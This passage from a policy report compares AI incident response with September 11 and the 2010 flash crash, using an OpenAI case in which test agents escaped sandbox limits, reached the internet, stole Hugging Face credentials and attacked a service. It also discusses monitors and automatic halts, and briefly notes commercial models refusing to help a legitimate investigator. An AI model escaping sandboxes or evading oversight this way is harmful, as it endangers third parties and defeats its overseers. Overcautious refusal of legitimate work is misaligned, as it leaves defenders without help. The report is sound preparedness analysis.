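These results are more useful as a list of gaps than as evidence of how officials would perform. The scenario skipped a week between its two halves, so it could not show whether officials would decide in time. RAND drew its participants from government, research organizations and universities, so the exercise did not test whether an AI company would call the government, or whom it would call. The hijacking drills at NEADS had a similar weakness, because the exercise team played the higher headquarters.

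CISA has run exercises that included companies. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe two from 2024 in *PREPARED, NOT PARALYZED*, a November 2025 review of federal preparedness written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The June exercise included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and both exercises contributed to a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. Egan and colleagues found that the government still lacked a comprehensive definition of an AI incident. They recommended regular joint exercises, a center where AI companies and infrastructure operators could share warnings, and a permanent board to investigate serious incidents.

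The board would have the power to subpoena records. Its closest predecessor, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lacked that power, finished only three major investigations and lost all its members when the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The July incident supports the recommendation. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study its agents' behavior. But at the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. The 9/11 Commission needed subpoenas to establish who had known what on September 11, and no outsider has yet been able to establish who knew what at OpenAI.

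### From recognition to transmission

Ortega cites September 11 as an example of successful containment because the FAA closed US airspace within an hour of the first crash. By then three planes had hit their targets, and the FAA needed no outside approval to give the order. This report infers the following comparison of individual steps from the records of the two cases; it does not come from Ortega, RAND or the Center for a New American Security.

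The two cases are most alike in how people failed to recognize what was happening. When American 77 went silent, Indianapolis Center assumed it had crashed, because that was the usual explanation. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that an internal service had been compromised and took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

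They seem to have seen a security flaw to repair, which was correct but incomplete. As on September 11, people in different parts of an organization had different pieces of the explanation. But OpenAI's staff had weeks to put the pieces together, and they all worked for one company.

Notification failed differently in the two incidents. On September 11, the FAA's Boston Center warned the military about American 11, but word of the other three flights came too late to be useful. In July, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not know they were its own. Hugging Face could not warn OpenAI privately because it did not know whose agents they were. It published a notice, and OpenAI responded by asking about its own data. An open line between AI companies, like the FAA's Domestic Events Network, might have helped if OpenAI's staff had thought their odd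 test results worth mentioning, since they could have done so without suspecting that anyone had been hacked.

Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they needed less than a day to agree on what had happened. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have been sure without the other's records, much as Boston Center and NEADS each had part of the information they needed to find American 11.

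In both incidents, a sensible security rule also shut out people who were trying to help. On September 11, the FAA could not use the secure telephone. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

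Lack of authority was the smallest problem in July, because OpenAI could stop its own tests at any time without asking a president or a cabinet secretary. Its on-call staff considered stopping a test in June and decided against it, so more authority would not have helped.

Shutting down every copy of the model took longer than deciding to do it. OpenAI began stopping the active tests on July 19. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running and shut that down too. The consequences were nothing like those of the shootdown order that never reached the pilots, since the main activity was already over. But a manager who relied on the July 23 report would have wrongly believed for six days that the shutdown was complete, as Cheney was wrong when he told Rumsfeld that the fighters had their instructions.

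### Where the comparison fails

On September 11 the FAA had the information and the military had the weapons. In an AI incident, the company running the system usually has both the information and the ability to shut the system down. This makes the chain of communication much shorter, but it leaves the decision to a company that may lose money or research time by stopping, while other people bear much of the harm if it continues. A government power to order a shutdown would matter most when a company refused to act or did not understand the danger, though officials would still depend on the company to tell them what was happening.

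A shutdown is also usually reversible. If OpenAI stops a test by mistake, it can restart it the next morning, but a pilot cannot undo shooting down an airliner. In this respect, pausing an AI system is more like Sliney's nationwide ground stop than a shootdown. But cutting off a model that a hospital or power company depends on could cause harm that restarting it would not repair.

The third difference is that software can be copied, which makes AI harder to contain. The hijackers had four planes with limited fuel, and the FAA could be sure that no more were in the air once it had landed every other aircraft. If an AI system spread to computers its developer did not control, the developer could shut down only the copies on its own computers. Participants in RAND's exercise faced this situation in the second half, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. In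 July the agents used outside computers to help carry out the attack, but OpenAI did not report that the model itself had escaped. The incident is therefore evidence about failures of detection and coordination, but offers little evidence about how to contain a system that has spread.

### What stock markets learned about automatic halts

If an incident moves too fast for consultation, a computer could stop it automatically. Stock markets have tried this. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9 percent below its previous close and regained much of the loss within about 20 minutes. According to a joint report that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large trader had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures when traders were already nervous. As the price fell,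 high-speed trading programs began buying and reselling the contracts among themselves.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause may not have been the only cause of the recovery, but no official could have chosen to stop trading at that moment and restart it five seconds later.

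The market-wide circuit breakers, which were supposed to halt all stock trading in a crash, were not triggered. Regulators had introduced them after the crash of 1987, and like the hijacking procedure, they were designed for a slower emergency. The first threshold was a fall of 10 percent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading.

The pause in futures trading also did not protect individual stocks. Some kept falling after futures began to recover, a few traded for a penny, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. An automatic halt at one AI company could fail in the same way if agents elsewhere kept running. Regulators responded to the flash crash by requiring trading pauses for individual stocks that applied on every exchange.

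On August 24, 2015, those pauses stopped trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the affected stocks. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice closed the market early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. An automatic halt can therefore change the behavior it is supposed to control, which is a reason for caution in using one on AI agents that can reason about the rules they work under.

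### False alarms and delegated authority

OpenAI described the July incident as a reason for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." It already had one that might have helped, the automatic review system from its commercial products, but had not used it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging but incomplete, since the company did not report how often the system would have interrupted harmless work.

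A simple calculation shows how many false alarms would be worth tolerating. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of a pause and *H* the harm the pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose that stopping a test costs $50,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1 percent. Suppose also that a monitor checks 100,000 test runs, 10 of them dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 100 runs. Only about 8 percent of its alarms are real, but that is still above 1 percent, so the company should pause at every alarm.

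These numbers are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real. In the earlier example based on the Pentagon, an officer needed to be at least 38 percent sure to shoot down an airliner. An AI company can act on far weaker evidence, as long as pausing does little harm. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, *C* would be much larger, so the company would need better evidence or a way to pause only the suspicious activity.

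People may not follow this arithmetic. Staff who have investigated 50 false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next one. The staff on call on June 27 let a test continue even though the alarm was real. If the test pauses automatically, somebody has to justify restarting it. The pause would be less useful if staff learned to approve every restart without looking.

Delegated authority is still needed for decisions that a computer cannot safely make. September 11 suggests that authority should be delegated further down when the action can be undone. Arnold and Marr launched the Otis fighters before they had approval, and the launch would have done little harm if the hijacking had turned out to be a false alarm. Shootdown authority was later delegated only as far as senior officers. By the same reasoning, any engineer on call could be allowed to stop an internal test, while the decision to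 cut off a widely used model would go to a senior executive or official. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could let a duty officer order a short pause that would lapse unless the secretary renewed it.

Even a short suspension of leading AI models could be dangerous at the wrong time. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and to work out what the attackers had done. If an official had responded to the first reports by suspending leading models everywhere, companies that relied on them for security would have lost part of their defense during an attack. An attacker might even set off a false alarm to weaken those defenses.
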